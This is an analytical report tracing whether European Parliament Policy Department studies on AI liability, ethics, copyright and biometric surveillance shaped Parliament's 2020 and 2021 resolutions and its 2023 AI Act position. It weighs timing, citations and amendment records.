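# How European Parliament Policy Department studies on AI were used in Parliament's resolutions and the AI Act

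## What does the Policy Department do, and how can its influence on a vote be recognised?

The European Parliament is the directly elected half of the European Union's legislature. It shares the power to pass laws with the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments, and both act on proposals from the European Commission, the EU's executive. On 20 October 2020 Parliament adopted three resolutions on artificial intelligence, covering ethics, civil liability and intellectual property. In June 2023 it adopted its position on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems. Several research services inside Parliament gave members material on these subjects. One of them, the Policy Department for Citizens' Rights and Constitutional Affairs ("the Policy Department", or "Policy Department C" in many documents), commissioned studies from outside academics for committees that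 drafted the texts. It is hard to tell whether those studies changed what Parliament adopted, because members can cite a study, or agree with it, and still have taken their text from somewhere else.

### The department and its studies

Parliament has far fewer staff than the Commission, whose proposals it examines. Pavese (2024), in *Parliament restructures, to better negotiate with Commission and Council*, put the Commission's workforce at over 32,000 and Parliament's at about 8,000, and quoted officials who said they often could not finish working through the Commission's proposals. The policy departments partly fill this gap. According to the European Parliament's *Policy departments and other sources of expertise available to committees*, they provide committees and other parliamentary bodies with analysis on request, from speaking points and short notes to full studies.

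Each policy department serves its own committees. The Policy Department now serves JURI (legal affairs), LIBE (civil liberties, justice and home affairs), AFCO (constitutional affairs) and EUDS, a special committee on the defence of European democracy. A sister unit covers petitions, women's rights and culture. In September 2024 Parliament's leaders approved a plan to split the department's parent body, the Directorate-General for Internal Policies, into four. By July 2025 the department was publishing as the Policy Department for Justice, Civil Liberties and Institutional Affairs. Studies published under this name continue the work published under the earlier one.

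A committee's coordinators decide which studies to order. Each political group may appoint one coordinator, and they meet behind closed doors, where they also share out reports and plan hearings. The department then finds an author and oversees the work. Some departments keep standing contracts for this purpose. In INOMICS's *Opportunity to provide expertise at the European Parliament*, an official on the budget side described a framework contract that lets two committees request written expertise as they need it. In slides for a conference of the library federation IFLA (2015), another policy department reported that its own specialists wrote about half of its publications, and that it used external experts mainly for longer pieces. Full studies, which this report covers, are therefore the most likely to have an outside author.

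For example, JURI requested the study *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2020), the Policy Department commissioned it, and Bertolini, then an assistant professor of private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, wrote it. The inside page lists a department official as the administrator responsible and carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the author's sole responsibility and do not necessarily represent Parliament's official position. Five years later, JURI went back to him for a new study under the same title (Bertolini, 2025). In practice, the disclaimer means that a committee that requests a study does not have to follow its advice or even discuss it, although authors generally present their studies at a committee meeting.

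Readers often credit the department with work from two other bodies, an easy mistake because Parliament publishes the output of all three on one "Think Tank" website. The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), which Parliament set up in 2013, is a separate service that writes briefings for individual members as well as for committees. EPRS's *Expertise for better law-making* describes how the service checks the Commission's impact assessments for committees and evaluates how existing laws work. EPRS also estimates "European added value", which is what the Union would gain by acting or lose by not acting. STOA, the panel for science and technology assessment, consists of 27 members of Parliament, and a unit within EPRS manages its studies. A resolution that follows an EPRS assessment is not evidence of the Policy Department's influence.

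### From draft report to vote

The European Parliament's *Handbook on the Ordinary Legislative Procedure* (2020) describes how a committee turns a Commission proposal into a parliamentary position. Resolutions pass through broadly the same stages. The coordinators give the file to a political group, which names a rapporteur. The other groups may name "shadow" rapporteurs to follow the file for them.

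The rapporteur writes the draft report, which is either a first set of amendments to a Commission proposal or the whole text of a resolution. A study can most easily influence the text at this stage, because one member with a few staff is choosing the words and no competing version exists yet. The handbook lists studies, hearings and workshops as optional steps just before the committee considers the draft.

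Other members can then table amendments until a deadline that the chair sets. Any member of Parliament can table one if a full or substitute member of the committee co-signs it. A study that arrives after the draft report but before this deadline can therefore still influence the text through any member who reads it, including political opponents of the rapporteur.

After the deadline for amendments, a study has much less chance to influence the text. The rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs meet to reconcile the political groups' positions and write compromise amendments, which merge several overlapping amendments or replace conflicting ones. Apart from technical corrections and the occasional oral amendment, the committee will see no other new wording. A late study can help negotiators choose between existing options, but it can hardly introduce a new one. The committee then adopts its report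 by simple majority.

In the plenary, where all members sit, only the responsible committee, a political group or one-twentieth of the members (36 at the time of the handbook) can table further amendments. An idea from a study published at this point would need a group willing to sponsor it within days or weeks. After the plenary vote, a study can affect only later stages.

This procedure was more complicated for the AI Act. Two committees, LIBE and the internal market committee (IMCO), handled it jointly under two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, and the European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023) for the committee stage ran to 351 pages. With so many amendments, it is hard to trace any single phrase. Parliament has since changed its rules, but the reform took effect on 16 July 2024 (EPRS, 2024), after all the votes at issue.

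### A request and a bargaining position

The texts of 2020 and 2023 differ in what they can do. The Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament can pass a resolution asking it to propose one, sometimes with a complete draft attached. The Commission may refuse, but it has agreed to answer within three months and to give detailed reasons for any refusal. Resolutions that don't make such a request only state a view.

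Parliament's negotiating position is a set of amendments to an existing bill. The Council draws up its own version of the bill, and both institutions must approve an identical text for it to become law. Their negotiators meet the Commission in talks known as trilogues, where the rapporteur leads Parliament's team. Any provisional deal goes back to the committee and then the plenary for approval. The talks can leave an amendment unchanged, weaken it or remove it.

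A study's effect is best traced in the position Parliament took into the talks, since the final law also reflects what governments would accept. Members can more easily endorse a bold recommendation in a request that the Commission can decline than in a bill they must negotiate line by line, so agreement with a study in 2020 is not quite as strong a sign of influence as agreement in 2023.

### Do members use in-house research?

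Little evidence is available, and none of it directly concerns the Policy Department's AI studies. *Politics of expertise in the European Parliament* (Elomäki and Haapala, 2023) looks most closely at members' habits, using 133 interviews with members, assistants, group staff and a few officials. Interviewees rarely mentioned the expertise of Parliament's own administration and talked far more about their group's advisers, their assistants and outside organisations. One official in a policy department said that groups sometimes voted down proposed study topics as too ideological, and that the unit took care to balance left-leaning and right-leaning experts. Some groups still distrusted the results. Larger groups relied more on their own staff and networks, while smaller ones were friendlier to the administration's work. Officials said that getting members to read it at all was a challenge.

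These findings give some reason to doubt that a study influences votes merely because a committee paid for it. But the interviews came from a project on gender in the political groups, the official was speaking of economic policy, and the interviews that Elomäki and Haapala cite date from November 2018 to May 2020, before any of the AI votes. Elomäki and Haapala also treat what people said as perceptions, which is sensible because a member may have been influenced by a study through an adviser's memo without knowing it.

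*Expertise in supranational politics* (Revesz, 2023), a doctoral thesis that traced four policymaking processes, is more favourable, finding that EPRS research played a "mid-range" role. Policymakers trusted the research, and it helped them to frame debates and talk to stakeholders on better terms. The effects were strongest outside the ordinary legislative procedure. If the same holds for the Policy Department, its studies had a better chance of influencing the 2020 resolutions than the AI Act. However, the Policy Department and EPRS are different services, and Revesz spent part of the doctorate at EPRS as a visiting scholar, according to the University of Nottingham.

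Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined the narratives in parliamentary documents on AI from 2020 to 2024, meaning the recurring stories about who is acting, who benefits and whether the problem can be solved. The results appear in *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Goldmann's institute, CAIS, a German centre for internet research. The narratives stayed largely the same throughout, even after the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. They featured heroes and beneficiaries more than villains, along with confidence that politics can govern AI and calls for coordinated regulation.

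Goldmann's conference paper *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments* is separate from the study with Plümer, though the two overlap in subject and period. It shows how such an analysis works in practice. Goldmann hand-coded about 1,400 narratives in 18 European Parliament documents and 25 German Bundestag documents from the same years, using categories from the Narrative Policy Framework, a method that breaks a policy text into elements such as characters, setting and plot. In both parliaments the most common plot was a "story of control", in which AI brings problems that policy can manage.

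Stable narratives do not prove that experts had no effect, since neither work measured expert advice. A parliament can keep describing AI as governable while it moves from regulating a technology to banning it, and a change of that size may depend on one clause. Advice given before 2020 may also have helped to form the narrative. However, the finding does weaken the broader claim that studies delivered between 2020 and 2024 changed Parliament's general outlook on AI.

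### Four tests of influence

One test of influence is whether the study was finished in time. It is the only test that can come close to settling a case by itself, and it can only count against influence, because a study that did not exist when members fixed a passage cannot have produced it. An early study shows only that members had the opportunity to use it. The relevant deadline is the date of the draft report or the amendment deadline, not the final vote, which may come months later. The date on a study is usually the month in which the author completed the manuscript, but the author may have shown the committee a draft or spoken at a hearing before then. Slowness is a known weakness of these studies. *Accompanying Expertise Provision to the European Parliament* describes a pilot that ALLEA, the federation of academies, is running with the policy departments to give committees quicker,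 ad hoc advice alongside comprehensive studies.

A resolution's citations, the "having regard to" lines at its head, also show whether Parliament formally took note of a study. A citation shows that somebody involved in the drafting knew of the study and thought it worth naming, but not which paragraph it affected, if any. Members can also add a citation by amendment after the substance has been drafted. A missing citation is even weaker evidence, since members read many documents that they never cite. This test is of little use for the AI Act, because a set of amendments to a Commission bill has no comparable place for listing background studies.

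If a study's advice reappears in the adopted text, the match is stronger evidence of influence the more unusual the advice was. Nearly every paper on AI recommends transparency and human oversight, so finding them in a resolution doesn't show where they came from. In a 2020 study, Bertolini advised lawmakers to write liability rules for one class of applications at a time and called sorting technologies by anticipated risk insufficient and unnecessary. Advice that specific would be recognisable in a text if Parliament took it, and a text that did the opposite would count against the study's influence on that point. But even a close match may mean that the study took the idea from Parliament, because authors also read Parliament's earlier resolutions. In preliminary results on health policy from 2019 to 2024, Bruyndonckx, in *Knowledge Use in the European Parliament's Health Policy*, found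 that about a third of the sources behind parliamentary studies were in-house.

The same idea may also have reached the text from a likelier source, such as a Commission paper, an EPRS assessment, another committee's opinion or a campaign group. Members told Elomäki and Haapala that they accepted direct input on draft reports and amendments from like-minded organisations, and one described how a political group's adviser had added and removed passages in a draft report to match the group's priorities. The balance of views among members may also explain the result. Costello and Thomson (2010), in *The policy impact of leadership in committees*, found that the position of the median member mattered more to Parliament's opinions than any characteristic of the rapporteur. If that is right, even a rapporteur fully convinced by a study can get its advice adopted only about as far as the median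 member will accept. The study may still have played a part when another source is likelier. A member who already wanted a ban may have used an academic's argument to persuade hesitant colleagues, and the documents would look much the same if the member had not.

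## Did the studies shape the October 2020 resolutions on liability, ethics and intellectual property?

JURI wrote all three resolutions. It also ordered a study on the subject of one of them, civil liability, so that resolution is the best test of whether the Policy Department's advice changed anything. Liability law determines who must compensate someone who suffers harm. AI makes this harder to settle, because a victim may be unable to find out whether the manufacturer, the owner, a software supplier or someone else caused an accident. Bertolini's 2020 study proposed a solution, but it reached JURI late and Parliament chose a different one.

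### The liability timetable

The rapporteur, Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right EPP group, set out a complete draft regulation on 4 May in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2020). JURI's members had tabled 430 amendments to it by 28 May, according to Parltrack, a website that compiles Parliament's records. Bertolini finished the study in July. JURI later agreed its compromise amendments and approved the report within a single week, according to Agence Europe. The plenary adopted it on 20 October by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

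The study therefore came too late to supply new wording, though it could still have helped negotiators choose among the May amendments. Bertolini had read Parliament's draft and criticised its definition of the liable party. The only influence the documents directly show is that of Parliament's draft on the study.

The European Parliament's adopted resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), cites the department's 2016 study *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* and a 2020 EPRS assessment of European added value, but not Bertolini. Voss had already cited the 2016 study in May, and the EPRS assessment was added later. Because somebody updated the list with new in-house research and left Bertolini out, the omission is a little more significant than a missing citation usually is.

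### The 2016 study and robots as legal persons

Nathalie Nevejans, a French legal scholar, wrote the 2016 study for JURI while the committee was working on an earlier resolution about robotics. The draft resolution raised the possibility of making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". A legal person is an entity, such as a company, that can own property, sue and be sued. Nevejans thought the idea unhelpful and inappropriate for robots, because a company can act only through the people who represent it, and an autonomous robot would have no such people.

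Parliament did not take this advice at first. In February 2017 it still asked the Commission to consider electronic personhood as a long-term option. In its 2020 liability resolution, however, Parliament stated that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". That sentence comes word for word from an amendment signed by the Spanish member Javier Nart, in Parltrack's *81 Amendments of Javier NART related to 2020/2014(INL)*. Voss had already dismissed the whole discussion of legal personality as obsolete.

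Parliament cited the 2016 study and eventually agreed with it, but by then there were other likely sources for its position. The Commission's Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies had also rejected legal personality in its November 2019 report. Nevejans may have helped turn opinion against the idea, but the 2017 vote shows that the study was not enough by itself.

Bertolini's newer study was more open to legal personality. He agreed that machines have no claim to rights of their own, but thought a legal fiction might be useful in some cases. His example was an online expert system that several firms modify and that also changes itself as it runs. Lawmakers could require such a system to register, hold capital and carry insurance. The firms behind it would own shares in it, and a victim could sue the system itself. Parliament ruled this out and kept to the department's older advice.

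### Where Bertolini and Parliament disagreed

Bertolini and Parliament both placed liability on whoever controls the risk. They also preferred a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, to a directive, which national parliaments must turn into their own law. Voss had already proposed both positions in May, so Parliament can't have taken them from Bertolini's July study. Bertolini and Parliament disagreed widely on most other points.

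| Question | Voss's draft, May 2020 | Bertolini's advice, July 2020 | Resolution, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable? | The "deployer" | One party, chosen separately for each class of technology | The frontend and backend "operator" |
| What if several parties qualify? | Joint liability | The victim still sues one party, which can recover money from the others | Joint liability, with the final cost split by degree of control |
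| When is liability strict? | For five listed types of high-risk system | Decided class by class | For high-risk systems, on a list left blank |
| Is there a cap on compensation? | Yes, the same for all high-risk systems | Only one fitted to the technology | Yes, the same for all high-risk systems |

Bertolini objected to a single law because AI covers too many different things. A self-learning toothbrush and a driverless car might both count as autonomous AI, but only the car merits a legislator's attention. European countries already have separate rules for medical malpractice and road accidents, and he did not think the use of AI in both fields was a reason to merge them. In the resolution, Parliament conceded that sector-specific rules are "preferable" but still found a general framework necessary, in almost the same words Voss had used in May.

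He had two main arguments against sorting technologies by risk. The first was that nobody had enough data on new devices to calculate how often they would cause harm or how serious it would be. The second was that two equally dangerous technologies might need different liable parties, perhaps the owner or producer for a driverless car and the operator for a drone.

JURI could have sided with him on this point by adopting existing amendments. Evelyne Gebhardt, who followed the file for the Socialist group, had tabled amendments in May to delete the high-risk category, as Parltrack's *Activities of Evelyne GEBHARDT related to 2020/2014(INL)* records. Her reason, which differed from his, was that accident victims need compensation whatever the system's risk label. By the time of the compromise talks, a major group had proposed dropping the category and an academic study supported doing so, but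 the committee kept it. This is stronger evidence against influence than the late date, because the committee could still have dropped the category.

It is harder to tell why the high-risk list disappeared. Voss had listed drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots and machines that clean public places. Parliament left the annex empty while still demanding an exhaustive list. Bertolini's doubts about measuring risk may have encouraged the removal, but a May amendment had already proposed that the Commission draw up the list.

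### A pedestrian hit by an automated car

Bertolini used the example of a road accident to show why he wanted victims to have a single party to sue. A partly automated car runs over a pedestrian on a zebra crossing. The cause may be an error in the car's system, the user's decision to switch on an automated function, the internet connection or the "smart" road. The pedestrian could sue the owner, the driver, the manufacturer, the internet provider, the company running the road infrastructure or, if the car came with a mobility service, its provider. Suing one of them risks a ruling that another was to blame, and suing all of them is expensive, so many victims would give up.

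Under his scheme, a law written for automated vehicles would make one party liable in advance, probably the owner or the producer. The pedestrian would sue that party without having to prove fault. The defendant would pay and could then recover money from whoever caused the accident, or spread the cost through insurance and prices.

Under Parliament's scheme, the pedestrian would first have to find out whether the car was on the high-risk list. Voss's list covered only the two highest levels of automation, so a partly automated car might well have been left off. If the car was listed, every operator would be strictly liable. The frontend operator, who benefits from the system and has some control over the risk, might be the owner or the mobility company. The backend operator would be a firm that continuously defines the technology's features and supplies data and support. The pedestrian could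 claim the full sum, up to the cap, from either operator, and the one who paid could recover a share from the other.

If the car was not listed, the operator would normally be liable only for fault. The law would presume fault, but the operator could avoid liability by proving that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed the updates.

Joint liability partly solves Bertolini's problem, since the pedestrian would not need to know which operator's mistake caused the crash. But the pedestrian would still have to work out who counted as an operator, and a backend operator that was also the producer would fall under the separate rules on defective products. Bertolini also warned that if several parties might be liable, they would all insure against the same accident, making the product more expensive. Parliament's text did require both frontend and backend operators to have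 insurance.

Parliament also changed the compensation limits in Voss's draft. He had proposed a maximum of €10 million for all deaths and injuries from one operation of a high-risk system, and €2 million for all property damage. The resolution set limits of €2 million for death or injury to "an affected person" and €1 million for property damage or for serious immaterial harm that causes a verifiable economic loss. If a pedestrian were the only person injured and had losses of €3 million, the draft would have covered the full loss, but the resolution would have covered only €2 million.

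The adopted text is unclear about accidents with several victims. The new caps seem to apply to each person, but Parliament kept a clause from the draft that reduces everyone's payment if the combined total exceeds the cap. Suppose the car injures five people, each with losses of €2 million. The draft would have covered all €10 million. The resolution would too if its cap applies per person, but if the leftover clause applies literally, the five would share €2 million, or €400,000 each.

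Bertolini accepted caps alongside strict liability, but warned that a single cap for different technologies could leave victims badly undercompensated. Parliament kept a single set of caps and lowered the amounts. He also advised against excluding whole categories of harm. Parliament amended the draft to cover some immaterial harm, but Nart had proposed that in May.

### From "deployer" to "operator"

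The study's strongest apparent influence is that the definitions in the adopted resolution use "operator" where Voss had used "deployer". Voss had made the deployer liable, meaning the person who decides on the use of an AI system, controls the risk and benefits from its operation. In footnote 238, Bertolini cited "deployer" as an example of an umbrella term that could cover several parties at once.

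But Parliament's term is broader than the one it replaced. Voss had deliberately left backend operators out of his definition and wanted to treat them like producers. Parliament included them unless the product liability rules already covered them. Following the footnote would have narrowed the definition instead.

The May amendments explain the change much better. Nart replaced "deployer" with "operator" throughout, and defined the operator as someone who has "a degree of control over a risk" arising from the system's use and who benefits from that use. Gebhardt's amendments divided the deployer into a frontend and a backend operator. Parliament adopted Nart's definition almost unchanged for the frontend operator.

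Both members took terms from the expert group's 2019 report. Out-Law, a legal news service, quoted the group's definition of the backend operator as the person "continuously defining the features of the relevant technology" and providing essential support. Parliament's version is very close to this. The University of Vienna's *JURI recommendations on liability regime for AI adopt concept of ‘frontend operator’* credits Christiane Wendehorst with developing the two terms in the expert group. The wording and dates support the claim, although the university has an interest in promoting its own professor.

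Nart had also proposed that, where there were several operators, the one with the most control should be strictly liable. Of these amendments, this came closest to Bertolini's single liable party, although the victim would still have had to work out which operator that was. Parliament chose joint liability, as Voss had proposed before the study existed.

### What became of the liability proposal

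The Commission responded on 28 September 2022 with a proposal for an AI liability directive, which the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page links to Voss's resolution. The proposal was much more modest than Parliament's request, since it was a directive rather than a regulation and left out strict liability for operators. It mainly aimed to make fault easier to prove, by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and by presuming a causal link in some cases. This also went against the position of Bertolini, who had argued in 2020 against relying on rules of evidence.

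In September 2024, EPRS recommended widening the proposed AI liability directive, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

Bertolini's second study for JURI came out that July. MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) reported that he considered the original proposal worse than no legislation. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*, he now recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems as the AI Act defines them, with one operator responsible to the victim.

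Five years after rejecting risk categories, he based a liability regime on one. The AI Act probably made this easier to accept, because the law now defined "high-risk", and he had conceded in 2020 that a precise and preferably closed list would give legal certainty. His view on who should pay had changed very little, and he still wanted the victim to have one party to sue. On strict liability for high-risk systems, the 2025 study is closer to Parliament's 2020 resolution than to his own earlier advice, so if either side persuaded the other, EU lawmakers may have persuaded him.

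### Ethics

Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist, was the rapporteur for the ethics resolution, which Parliament adopted by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. Parliament asked the Commission for a regulation covering anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, robotics and related technologies in the EU. High-risk technologies would need human oversight and have to meet requirements on safety, transparency, bias, privacy, and social and environmental effects. National authorities would assess their risks and compliance, and issue a European certificate of ethical compliance to those that passed. These assessment duties were an early version of ones that later appeared in the AI Act debate.

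The resolution cites five STOA papers, including *The ethics of artificial intelligence: Issues and initiatives*, but no Policy Department study. The department had a relevant one, Nevejans's 2016 study, part of which covered ethical principles for robotics. JURI cited that study in the liability resolution but not in this one.

The principles more likely came from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published ethics guidelines in April 2019. The guidelines set out nearly the same list in seven requirements, which included human oversight, safety, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, and social and environmental well-being. The evidence that STOA informed this resolution is stronger than the evidence that the department did, but it consists only of citations.

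### Intellectual property

The third resolution, drafted by the French liberal Stéphane Séjourné, passed by 612 votes to 66, with 12 abstentions. Unlike the other two, it did not formally ask the Commission to propose a law. Séjourné cited no department study in his draft.

The main change during the procedure concerned works that AI produces. In the draft, Séjourné suggested that some of them could be treated as equivalent to intellectual works and receive copyright, which would belong to the person who lawfully prepared and published them. Parliament was much more cautious in the adopted resolution. It distinguished works that people make with the help of AI from works that AI generates autonomously, and said that the latter might not qualify for copyright because originality is tied to a natural person. This brought the text closer to existing EU case law, which protects an author's "own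 intellectual creation". Any copyright lawyer could have supplied that argument, so the change is not evidence of the department's influence.

The department addressed the question in July 2025, when it published *Generative AI and Copyright*, which Nicola Lucchi wrote for JURI. Lucchi argued that the EU's copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, were poorly suited to training generative AI. Lucchi also called for clearer opt-outs for authors, more transparency about training material and fair licensing.

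JURI was already working on a resolution on the same subject, again with Voss as rapporteur. Voss (2025) presented the draft, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, on 27 June, before the study came out. The first 370 amendments, in the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2025), date from 16 September, and the first concerns the citation list. Members therefore had several weeks to cite the published study or borrow from it, a better opportunity than JURI had with Bertolini's study in 2020. But authors' groups had been making similar demands on transparency and payment, so finding those demands in Parliament's later resolution would not by itself show that they came from Lucchi.

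## Did the studies lead Parliament to seek bans on biometric surveillance?

In October 2020, the month it adopted its ethics resolution, Parliament rejected an amendment from the left-wing GUE/NGL group asking for a moratorium on facial recognition in public spaces. In June 2023 it voted to ban real-time facial recognition there altogether. By then the Policy Department had published two studies on the subject, in July 2020 and August 2021, but neither recommended that ban, and one argued against it.

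### What the two studies advised

Facial recognition is one form of remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by their face, gait or similar traits. Police can do this in real time, as people walk past a camera, or afterwards from recordings, which EU documents call "post" identification.

LIBE requested the first study from Gloria González Fuster, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. In *Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement* (González Fuster, 2020), she asked how the use of AI in policing, criminal justice and border control affects fundamental rights. She used only existing material, mainly EU laws and policy documents, but also reports from regulators, academics, industry and civil society.

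González Fuster's main finding was that the safeguards in the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, do not necessarily apply to police work, although many politicians assumed they would restrain police use of AI. A separate Law Enforcement Directive offers similar but weaker guarantees, and national governments can add exemptions. She advised lawmakers to examine these gaps first, and to write rules suited to policing instead of a general framework that police exemptions would later undermine.

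She wrote that live facial recognition in public spaces demanded urgent attention and "possibly a specific response", but did not specify whether that should be a ban, a moratorium or a set of conditions. She also warned that the subject should not distract lawmakers from other algorithms used by police.

Christiane Wendehorst, whose "operator" terms had already appeared in the liability resolution, wrote the second study with Yannic Duller for JURI and the Petitions Committee. They examined both public and private uses, and divided biometric techniques into identification (who someone is), categorisation (what sort of person they are) and detection (what they feel or intend). For each kind, they set out the ethical problems and checked whether existing law and the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act dealt with them.

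According to Pingen (2021) in *Study on Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection*, Wendehorst and Duller thought the main problem with identification was the stored template that makes a person recognisable. Anyone who obtains the template can trace that person, who cannot easily change their face. Wendehorst and Duller considered most other problems less specific to biometrics. In extracts reproduced in Security Delta's *Trends in Security Information*, they gave the example of software that works out someone's age, which might use wrinkles or a shopping history. The risk comes mainly from what the operator does with the answer.

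If the harm lies mostly in how biometric techniques are used, it makes sense to regulate those uses and leave the techniques legal. Wendehorst drew that conclusion when she presented the study and, according to the University of Vienna, wanted the techniques restricted and further regulated, "but not banned".

The Commission had put real-time police identification on its list of prohibited practices in Article 5, with exceptions. Wendehorst and Duller proposed a different structure, summarised in JD Supra's *European Parliament publishes briefing*. They would have added two items to the prohibited list: total or comprehensive surveillance of people's private or working lives, and infringements of mental privacy and integrity. A new section on "restricted" applications would have covered real-time identification by police and others, as well as later identification, emotion recognition and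 biometric categorisation. An employer that tracked a worker's every movement would then probably break the law, while police could legally scan a station for a wanted man if they met the conditions.

### The 2021 resolution on policing

Parliament first moved towards a moratorium on facial recognition in January 2021, when it asked the Commission, in a resolution on military and public uses of AI, to assess one "until the technical standards can be considered fully fundamental rights-compliant", in the words of Wahl's summary in the journal eucrim. The vote was 364 to 274, with 52 abstentions, according to Biometric Update's *New European Parliament guidelines for AI and facial recognition invite moratorium consideration*.

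LIBE's own resolution, drafted by the Bulgarian Socialist Petar Vitanov, was much tougher. Parliament adopted it on 6 October 2021 by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. In *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (European Parliament, 2021), members called for:

- a moratorium on police use of facial recognition to identify people, except victims of crime, until it met conditions on accuracy, bias, safeguards and proven need;
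- a permanent ban on automated recognition of other features, such as gait and voice, in public spaces;
- a ban on any police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces;
- a ban on police use of private facial recognition databases such as Clearview AI's.

Parliament also opposed using AI to predict who is likely to commit a crime. It wanted a permanent ban on recognising people by their walk, but only a moratorium on recognising them by their face.

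Some members tried to remove the ban on biometric mass surveillance but failed by 403 votes to 259, with 30 abstentions, according to figures Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member, gave to Biometric Update (*European Parliament wants to keep option for biometrics surveillance ban*).

Parliament cited neither department study. Wendehorst and Duller's study was published in August 2021, too late for LIBE, which had tabled its report on 13 July. González Fuster's study narrowly missed the opening stage. She completed her manuscript in July 2020 and described Vitanov's draft report as already under discussion. LIBE's amendments are dated 20 July 2020, and one of them, in Parltrack's records, contains the resolution's warning about remote identification in public places and at airport border gates, almost word for word. Her study could still have helped members during the compromise talks,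 which lasted until June 2021.

However, several of the main demands can be traced more clearly to other sources. Parliament explained its opposition to predictive policing by citing a LIBE trip to the United States in February 2020, when police in New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, told members that they had abandoned such programmes. The condition attached to the moratorium repeats the January 2021 resolution. The list of features covered by the permanent ban (gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice and other signals) closely follows one that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, used in June 2020 when he supported a moratorium.

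Parliament's position matches González Fuster's most closely on EU-funded research. She criticised the lack of transparency in EU-funded security projects, a less common complaint than bias or opacity. Parliament then objected to iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded "smart lie-detection system" tested on travellers, and asked the Commission to stop funding research likely to lead to indiscriminate mass surveillance. But Breyer had already gone to court in 2019 to obtain documents about iBorderCtrl, so Parliament had a well-informed critic of the project among its own members.

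### The 2023 vote and the police exceptions

The choice of lead committees for the AI Act probably made the second study less likely to influence it. In autumn 2021 Antonio Tajani, who chaired the conference of committee chairs, recommended that IMCO (internal market) share the lead with JURI, ActuIA reported. Parliament's leaders eventually paired IMCO with LIBE, the committee behind the 2021 policing resolution. Wendehorst and Duller had written their detailed redraft of the proposal for two other committees.

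Brando Benifei, the Socialist co-rapporteur from IMCO, had already called for the Act to include the ban on biometric surveillance. Muller (2023) reports in *Biometric Recognition* that by March 2023 both co-rapporteurs wanted to widen the Commission's prohibition. The two committees approved the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, and the plenary adopted it on 14 June by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. In separate votes, the plenary rejected the EPP's attempt to let police use real-time identification to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and locate suspects in serious crimes.

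There was a serious case for those exceptions. When someone abducts a child, police may have only a few hours, and searching recordings the next day may be too late. Courts already authorise phone taps and house searches, which can reveal far more about a person than a camera match. A judge could limit a facial search to one named person, one place and a short period. Victims also have rights to life and safety, which a total ban disregards even when the threat is specific and imminent. Parliament had accepted part of this argument in 2021, when it exempted the identification of crime victims from its moratorium.

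Opponents replied that police cannot scan only the person they are looking for, because the system has to analyse every face in a station to find one, including those of people on their way to a protest or a clinic. Once a city has the cameras and software, a government can extend the permitted purposes by changing a law. Parliament had also warned in 2021 that false alerts could far outnumber correct ones. Suppose 100,000 people pass through a station in a day, two of them are wanted, and the system finds both but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. Police would then receive about 100 false alerts, or 50 for each correct one.

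When critics point to errors, supporters of exceptions can reply that officers can check each alert and that the software may improve. But better software would still scan everyone, which critics also object to. The two sides disagree mainly about whether such a system, once it exists, can be controlled by judges and by laws that limit it to narrow purposes. Wendehorst and Duller thought the law could do this, so their study was more useful to the EPP than to the members who won the vote.

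### How the bans compare

The governments in the Council wanted more freedom for their police. By November 2023, negotiators were prepared to allow police some use of remote biometric identification in return for other bans, Biometric Update reported in *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*.

| Practice | Advice in the department's studies | Resolution, October 2021 | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final Article 5 |
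|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time identification in public spaces | 2020: possibly special rules. 2021: restrict | Moratorium on police facial recognition, ban on mass surveillance | Banned for all users | Banned for police, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent grave threats or locate serious-crime suspects |
| Later identification from recordings | 2021: restrict | Same moratorium for faces | Banned, unless a court authorises it for a serious crime | Not banned, but high-risk |
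| Biometric categorisation | 2021: restrict | No separate ban | Banned for sensitive traits | Banned for inferring listed traits, such as race, religion or sexual orientation |
| Emotion recognition | 2021: restrict, and ban infringements of mental privacy | Doubts about its scientific validity | Banned in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
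| Predictive policing | 2020: regulate police algorithms | Opposed for individuals and groups | Banned if based on profiling, location or past offences | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Scraping of facial images | No main recommendation | Ban on police use of private databases | Untargeted scraping banned | Untargeted scraping banned |

The department's studies recommended restricting most of the uses that Parliament sought to ban in 2023. On real-time identification, the final law is closer to the second study than Parliament's position was, because the law permits police use under conditions. This is weak evidence that the study influenced the law, since the Commission had proposed similar exceptions four months before the study appeared and national governments fought to keep them.

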